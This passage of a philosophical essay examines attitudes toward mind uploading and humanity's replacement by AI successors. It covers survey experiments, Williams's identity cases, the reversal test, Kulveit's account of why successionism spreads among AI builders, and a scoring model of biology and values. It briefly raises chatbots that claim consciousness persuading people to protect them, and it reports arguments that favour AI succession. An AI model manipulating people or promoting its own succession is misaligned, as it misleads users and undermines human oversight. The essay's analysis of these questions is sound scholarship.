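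In one experiment, visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, read that the scientist's mind had moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference to their approval. If people mainly wanted minds to run on living tissue, they should have approved of the chimpanzee more than the computer, although the chimpanzee has other drawbacks. But only about forty people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

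In a second experiment at the library, the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule, in case the needle had disgusted people. In some versions his brain stopped but his heart kept beating, and in others both stopped. Some versions also described how he felt afterwards. None of this made a significant difference either.

Differences between the participants mattered more than differences between the stories. People who enjoyed science fiction were more approving, while those who attached moral weight to purity, including things like chastity and decency, were more likely to condemn the scientist. Both patterns appeared among Americans, Finnish students and both groups of library visitors. Sexual disgust also predicted condemnation in the two samples where Laakasuo and colleagues measured it, but disgust at germs did not. Religious Americans disapproved more than other Americans, but in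 Finland religion made no difference once the researchers controlled for moral attitudes.

The researchers began without specific hypotheses and tried many possible predictors. They point out that testing twelve predictors, each at the usual 5% level, gives about a 46% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹²). Purity and science fiction are unlikely to be false positives, because they predicted people's answers in every sample, but they leave most of the variation in those answers unexplained.

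The results about death are less secure. People who were more anxious about dying tended to approve of the upload, but this link faded when the analysis included disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues also say that people who condemn suicide were more approving, and infer that participants did not see uploading as a kind of death. But they describe high scores on their suicide scale as showing acceptance of suicide. If that description is right, people who accepted suicide were more approving of uploading, which would fit the conclusion that participants did see it as a kind of death.

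All this concerns one man's decision about himself, so it doesn't show what people would think if everybody did the same and no biological humans remained. It does suggest that some people would oppose an upload world because the process feels unclean to them. They might still object if every human value continued, and a questionnaire that measured only approval would count them as attached to the human species.

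### One procedure, two descriptions

Participants in the upload studies read that the scientist "wakes up", which comes close to telling them that he survived. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams showed how much such wording can matter. He imagines that two people, A and B, enter a machine that gives A's body all of B's memories and character, and B's body all of A's. A learns beforehand that one of the two resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and he must choose which for purely selfish reasons. It seems sensible for him to send the money to B's body, because his memories and character will be there, which suggests that a person goes wherever his mind goes.

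Williams then tells a second story. Someone says that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first erase your memories and give you false ones that match another person's life. You would still dread the pain, and you would also dread losing your memories. Here a person seems to stay with his body. But the same thing happens to A's body in the first story. The second story differs only in that Williams addresses the body's owner as "you" and leaves out B.

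The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno tested cases of this kind in 2010. When they asked people in general terms what someone needs to survive, most answers mentioned memory or other features of the mind. When they described a patient who would lose those features in brain surgery and then undergo something painful, most people said that he would feel the pain. Participants who had considered the patient still tended to favour the mind when they returned to the general question. Nichols and Bruno took this as some support for the view that psychological features are what matter, though they agreed with Williams that framing affects people's verdicts.

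A world of uploads can also be described in two ways. In one description, humanity moves into computers, where everyone goes on remembering their childhoods and loving their families. In the other, technicians record and kill you and everybody else, then start programs that believe they are the people who died. A reader could welcome the first and be appalled by the second, even though both describe the same procedure. Each description assumes, without stating it, an answer to whether people survive, and most of the disagreement is about that question. Someone who has already settled it should be able to give the same verdict on both.

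### Attachment to the way things are

Everyone who answers these questions lives in a world that humans run, so their preference for human successors might partly be a preference for whatever already exists. The same suspicion applies to answers about the experience machine. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that gave you any experiences you liked. He expected people to refuse because they want to live in contact with reality, but they might also refuse because they prefer the life they already have.

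In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could stay or leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, they divided roughly evenly. The split was similar when he said they were really rich artists in Monaco, but most chose to stay when he said they were really in prison. If contact with reality had been their main concern, far more of them should have left for Monaco. Many people evidently want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real.

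Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a general version of this check, the reversal test, in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, she should explain why the present amount happens to be the best. If she can't, she is probably just attached to the status quo.

To apply the reversal to peaceful succession by AI, suppose that the Earth has belonged to AIs for ten thousand years. They are conscious and value friendship, fairness and music as we do. They learn how to grow humans who would share these values. Some of the AIs propose to make no new AIs, live out their lives and leave the planet to the humans. Would that be better than continuing as they are?

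A reader who dislikes succession by AI might say that these AIs should stay too, and so reject the change in both directions. She may simply be biased towards the status quo, but she may also think that those already here have a claim on the future, or that any transition on this scale is too risky. Bostrom and Ord accept that such reasons can be good ones. But these reasons apply equally to human and AI incumbents, so they don't depend on biology.

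Another reader might want the humans to take over. She can't be defending the status quo, and since both sides have the same values, biology does seem to matter to her. But she is human, and may just be favoring her own kind. To find out whether a preference for biology is anything more than that, we would have to ask one of the AIs, and an AI trained on human writing might not be impartial.

### Children, descendants and invaders

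The names people use for AI successors may change their answers, as Williams's two descriptions do. Moravec called future machines "mind children", and Hanson has adopted the phrase. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit quotes Moravec as saying that he is less alarmed than others because he considers the machines "our progeny". Kulveit also quotes Sutton, who compares AI to children whom people guide and teach but who eventually "grow into their own beings".

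Calling AIs our "children" is partly true as a claim about lineage, since people make AIs and AIs learn from people. But parents also expect to die before their children, leave them their property and accept that they will choose their own way of life. Anyone who agrees that AIs are our children has therefore come close to agreeing that they should inherit the Earth and that we shouldn't impose our values on them, before anyone has argued for either conclusion. Hanson's "descendants" is more restrained, but he uses it for both future humans and AIs, which hides the difference his critics care about most.

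Hostile labels have the same fault. "Invaders" come from elsewhere and use force, as Alexander's alien fleet does, but AI need not do either. People usually "replace" a thing because it is worn out or they have found a better one, so the word can imply that the humans were inferior or no longer useful, even when everyone in the story dies peacefully in old age. "Succession" sounds neutral but can suggest a rightful claim, because it also describes an heir taking the throne.

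Opposing sides can also use the same word to mean different things. Kulveit objects to successionism, arguing that most people want their children to inherit the future. He means human children, but Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, could agree with that statement and draw the opposite conclusion.

None of the experiments described above varied what the AIs were called. Researchers could test this simply by describing the same AIs to everyone, calling them "children" for some participants and "replacements" for others, and asking which future was better. They should also ask what participants assumed about violence, consciousness and upbringing. If "children" led people to imagine machines that had grown up in human families, the two groups would be judging different cases, and their different verdicts might be reasonable.

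### Why successionist stories appeal to those who build AI

Kulveit mainly asks why successionism might spread among people in the AI industry, whether or not it is true. Most of them know the basic argument that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control, and they are helping to build such minds. They also want to think of themselves as good. He expects this to cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

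He lists other sources of tension. It is sad to think that AI may make human work and achievement irrelevant, and frightening that it may end in catastrophe. Nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. People who have learned from the last few centuries that technology makes life better find it hard to accept that AI might not.

In Kulveit's account, people constantly recombine old ideas, and the combinations that relieve a common tension tend to catch on. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves several tensions at once. In this story, the engineers are heroes, the future will be good, and humanity's obsolescence is a kind of parenthood. Many of the ideas behind it were already in circulation, including disgust at human cruelty, the comparison of species loyalty with racism, and claims about the inevitable direction of history. Kulveit admits that successionism is a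 less common way to relieve the tension than telling oneself that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good people to build AI first.

AI systems could help the story gain acceptance. Chatbots that claim to be conscious or form close bonds with users may persuade people to protect them, although companies have an incentive to train their products to seem harmless and content. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. If a reminder of a few sentences can double the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad, a skilled persuader could presumably do more. Even if most people in a future poll approved of AI successors, that would then be weak evidence that they had learned anything about which successors are good.

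Kulveit's account is plausible, but he supports it with quotations rather than measurements. He says the tension should be strongest among those closest to the development of advanced AI, so successionism should be more common among them than among similar engineers in other fields. Critch's figures can't confirm this because he gives none for anyone else. The theory also fits some successionists badly. Shiller, for example, doesn't build AI and made his case in 2017, when the tension was presumably much weaker. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not how people first come up with it.

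One person who replied to Kulveit complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and added that one could write much the same post about the fear of AI. Another strongly disagreed and called the analysis brilliant. Kulveit said that he had notes for a similar piece on the "doom memeplex", the cluster of ideas around AI catastrophe. He had said openly that he was setting aside the question of whether successionism is true. He believes it is false and dangerous, and gives some of his reasons in an appendix. One is that humanity is still far from the limits of its own wisdom and should improve itself before it considers handing over to anyone.

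Suppose he is right about the motive. If an engineer would come to believe that a succession was good whether or not it was, his belief isn't evidence for or against it. A drug company's chemist hopes that a new drug works, but we find out from the trial. Similarly, we can judge Shiller's argument by asking whether artificial minds could really have better lives and whether we owe anything to people who don't exist yet. Shiller's opponents have motives too. Rosa wants the future to belong to Lena's family, and she would want that even if his argument were sound.

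## Whether biology and values can be weighed separately

Most arguments about these cases compare two futures that differ in one feature, and judge how much that feature matters by whether, and by how much, the verdicts differ. The feature may not matter equally in another pair of futures, though it is easy to assume that it does.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) retells a famous argument of this kind that James Rachels made in 1975. One man deliberately drowns his innocent cousin. Another man plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems worse than the other. Rachels inferred that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference here, and therefore makes none when a doctor ends a patient's life.

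Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, denied that a factor must make the same difference in every case. Perhaps killing adds nothing to the guilt of a man who already wants his cousin dead, but matters a good deal for a doctor who wishes her patient well. Anyone who rules this out in advance is treating value as a sum of fixed amounts, the assumption that Hiller's apples and oranges cast doubt on. Kant's view of happiness, one of Brown's examples, doesn't fit such a sum, because Kant thought it better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but worse for a vicious one.

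G. E. Moore had already warned against adding up values in this way. The first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, describes wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Philosophers call these organic unities. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) explains the idea with a person's life. Many people would prefer a life that gets steadily better to one with equally good days in the opposite order, although the two lives would be equally good on the simplest view, that a life is worth the sum of its days.

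Moore also distinguishes a part from a means. A good thing can't exist without its parts and may also depend on its means, but only the parts belong to it. Hanson's poll respondents seemed to treat human biology as a means of keeping human values. If biology is only a means, losing it doesn't matter in a story where the values are sure to survive. But if living humans are part of what makes a future good, their absence matters even then.

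### Two people score four futures

Suppose Ana and Ben each score the four futures on the grid:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 90 | 90 |
| Values only | 70 | 40 |
| Biology only | 50 | 35 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 |

For Ana, values add 40 points whether humans survive (90 − 50) or not (70 − 30), and biology adds 20 whether values survive (90 − 70) or not (50 − 30). The interaction is the amount by which the weight of one factor changes when the other is present:

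V(1,1) − V(0,1) − V(1,0) + V(0,0).

Ana's interaction is 90 − 70 − 50 + 30 = 0. For Ben, values alone add 10 points and biology alone adds 5, but the two together add 60. His interaction is 90 − 40 − 35 + 30 = 45.

Testing Ben with only one pair of futures can mislead us about how much he values biology. He gives 35 to humans with alien values and 30 to machines with alien values, so biology seems to be worth 5 points to him. He gives 90 to the future that keeps both humans and human values, so if biology were always worth 5 points, he would give 85 to a future of AIs that share human values, with no humans left. He gives it 40. If we start from the future that keeps both, we overestimate the combined loss instead. He would lose 50 points if only biology disappeared and 55 if only human values did, for a total of 105, but his best and worst futures are only 60 points apart.

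Suppose that Ana and Ben both call a future acceptable if it scores at least 60. Ana accepts the AIs that share human values and rejects the humans with alien ones. Ben rejects both. His judgments are consistent, though a successionist might object that he refuses the AIs for not being human and then refuses the humans too. Ben wants humans who care about what humans now care about, and neither future contains any.

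However, rejecting both split futures doesn't prove an interaction. Cleo scores the four futures 90, 55, 55 and 20, in the same order as the table. Her interaction is zero because biology and values each add 35 points, whether or not the other is present. She still rejects both split futures because biology or values alone brings the score only to 55, short of 60.

Asking people to rank the futures doesn't reveal the difference either, because Ana and Ben rank all four in the same order. A gamble like Christiano's would separate them. We could offer each of them either AI successors with human values for certain, or an even chance between keeping both continuities and keeping neither. The gamble is worth 60 to both, so Ana should choose the AIs and Ben should gamble. (Real people may also refuse a gamble because they dislike risk, which would make their answers harder to read.)

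A ranking can show that two factors interact if the effect of one changes direction depending on the other, as it does in Kant's view. Someone might want humans to survive if human values do, but prefer paperclip machines to humans who have sunk to wanting only paperclips. No scores consistent with this ranking could give biology a fixed weight.

Brown thinks Kagan's fallacy is really a mistake about how to divide things into parts. The error comes from adding the values of parts that overlap. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, as the naive view holds, then the value of "humans survive and humans survive" would be twice the value of "humans survive". But the two mean the same thing, so their values must be equal, which is possible only if both are zero. If the parts don't overlap, almost any set of scores can be written as a sum.

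Even Ben's scores can be reproduced by adding points. Suppose a future gets 35 points if at least one of the two continuities survives, 30 if it is anything except "biology only", 25 if it is anything except "values only", and −25 if it loses at least one continuity. The future that keeps both then gets 35 + 30 + 25 = 90, and the one that keeps only values gets 35 + 30 − 25 = 40. The same rules give Ben's other two scores, 35 for biology only and 30 for neither.

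These parts are strange, and none of them could exist by itself. No future could contain the fact that at least one continuity survives without also containing a fact about which. Brown argues that the values of such incomplete parts make no practical difference, because only the values of wholes matter. If so, there may be no useful answer to what the survival of the species is worth "on its own", since surviving humans would always have some values. But Ben's scores for the four futures don't change, and we still can't predict one difference between those scores from another.

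### What four positions predict

Someone who cares only about values might score the grid 90, 90, 30 and 30, in the order used above. Someone who cares only about the species might give 90, 30, 90 and 30. Someone who thinks both are needed might give 90, 30, 30 and 30, with an interaction of 60. Ben is close to this last position.

Another possibility is that people care about a relationship, either descent from us or loyalty to our own group. The grid can't identify this position because it doesn't record where the successors came from or which group the judge belongs to. More cases are needed. The table shows how each position would compare four futures with one in which humans keep their values:

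| What matters | New AIs with human values | Uploads | Humans with alien values | Evolved aliens with human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only values | As good | As good | Much worse | As good |
| Only the species | Much worse | Much worse | As good | Much worse |
| Both together | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| Descent | Depends on whether construction counts | As good | As good | Much worse |
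| Loyalty | Depends on who counts as "us" | Depends on who counts as "us" | As good, if they still count as "us" | Much worse |

Comparing uploads with Christiano's simulated aliens is useful if we stipulate that the aliens happen to share human values. Neither group has living tissue and both share human values, so someone who still prefers the uploads is probably moved by descent or loyalty.

The importance of descent probably depends on the successor's values too. People and aliens could build identical paperclip maximizers. If descent from us always made a successor better by the same amount, the one people built would be the better successor. I doubt many people would take comfort in that, and some would be ashamed of having built it. Those who care about descent may care about it only when the successor also has good values.

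### Loyalty to the species

Bernard Williams defends a form of loyalty to human beings in *The Human Prejudice*. He denies that the universe has a point of view from which human beings are either important or trivial, so people who feel insignificant beside the galaxies are judging themselves by a standard that doesn't exist. Human beings are important to us. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how clever or self-aware they are.

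Critics call the preference for human beings a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that racists usually justify themselves with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without such claims. He admits that this difference doesn't prove the preference innocent. But he asks why the critics' favourite qualities, such as rationality and self-awareness, should count for more. If they count because we value them, we value human beings too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are again relying on the point of view of the universe. The same question applies to Shiller's case for artificial successors.

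Williams then imagines the arrival of benevolent aliens who have long run peaceful societies and found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble. They will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist out of loyalty to their species, which Williams compares to a people's loyalty to its own culture. He thinks we already have this loyalty, but rarely notice it because no other creature on Earth can argue for its own side. Finally, he supposes that the aliens decide things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He asks, "Which side are you on?", and doubts that people who rely only on universal principles could be sure of having a good reason to refuse.

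Peter Singer answered him in a written reply, quoted in Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), that rejects the tribal instinct and says, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Tyler Cowen raised the case again on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2023). Singer said he would side with wiser aliens if they gave full weight to human interests and still found that the world would be better without humans. Cowen then asked about aliens who were merely happier than humans, and Singer still sided with them because their victory would produce more happiness overall. He said he might not know what to do if there were no common measure of happiness.

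Singer doesn't fit any row of the table, because he would give up both the human species and most of what humans now care about if the result contained enough well-being. We therefore can't infer from his disagreement with Williams how either would judge successors who shared all our values.

Williams's version of the story also includes harm to the living, a common fault in these thought experiments. Someone who resists the aliens might be defending people's lives or their culture, and feel no loyalty to the species. If the aliens took over as peacefully as the friendly guests did, loyalty to the species would be a much better explanation of any remaining objection.

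Loyalty also makes the verdict depend on who is judging. If an alien felt about its species as Williams feels about ours, it would side with the aliens, and Williams would have no reason to think it mistaken. Humans may reach the same verdict from loyalty or from the belief that the human species is valuable in itself, but someone who holds that belief should expect a fair-minded alien to recognise that value too.

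Julian Savulescu, another of Williams's critics, calls species membership arbitrary because it depends on facts about genes or interbreeding. He imagines that we discover half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects we wouldn't be much bothered. Grau, who defends Williams, agrees, but says this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species has no moral weight. Our everyday concept of humanity is older than genetics, and in Grau's view it would include our silicon neighbours.

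This answers Savulescu, but it makes Williams's argument less useful for defending biological continuity. If the silicon neighbours are human because they have always lived among us as humans, the loyalty seems to depend on a shared life. It might then extend to AIs raised among humans, as might Panickssery's attachment to her "kind". A defender of the species who wanted to exclude such AIs would have to say what the neighbours have that the AIs would lack.

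Savulescu and Singer also reject Williams's attack on impartial ethics. Utilitarians often ask what an ideal observer, impartial and aware of everyone's suffering, would want. Williams says that anyone who took on all that suffering would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Savulescu and Singer reply that the observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau answers that so much suffering would torment the observer whatever joys came with it. Even if he is right about the experience, it needn't be a good guide to what the world is worth, just as a nurse who felt all her patients' pain at once would be in no state to decide whom to treat first.

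### When an interaction needs an argument

Ben's defence is almost too convenient, because someone who merely finds machines creepy could also reject both split futures by saying that humans and their values matter only together. No comparison between two futures could then count against that person's view. Ben's 90 can be split into a starting level of 30, plus 10 for values, 5 for biology and 45 for the interaction between them. Any four scores can be split this way, so the 45 adds nothing to his verdicts until he gives a reason for it.

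He might appeal to self-referring values, such as Rosa's wish for Lena to have children. But if the "values only" future leaves those out, their absence partly explains his score of 40, and the supposed interaction may come from a badly described case.

A better reason might start from Williams's remark that human values express our humanity. Perhaps lullabies, marriage vows and courage in old age matter partly because of the kind of creature that has them, so AIs that kept them up would preserve only part of what made them good. Relief from pain seems different, since it is good for anything that can suffer. If this is Ben's reason, his interaction should be large for lullabies and small for pain relief. We could test that by asking him about futures that each keep only one value. If his interaction were just as large for pain relief, we would have good grounds to doubt his explanation.

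Ben needs to give an argument, but so does anyone who takes the weight of biology from one pair of futures and applies it to another, because they are assuming that biology and values don't interact. That is a sensible starting assumption, since it is simple and makes predictions that can fail, but Ben's scores show that it can be false.

Some conclusions hold whether or not biology and values can be weighed separately. Suppose human values survive in two futures, and Ben gives 90 to the one with humans and 40 to the one without them. If the two are alike in every other way, then biology matters to him when human values survive. A single pair of cases can show that a factor sometimes matters, but not that it never does. Rachels needed to show that a factor never matters, and so does anyone who infers from the paperclip factories that the species is worthless. A person may not care whether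 humans or machines run the factories, but still care very much whether there are humans in a world with friendship and music.
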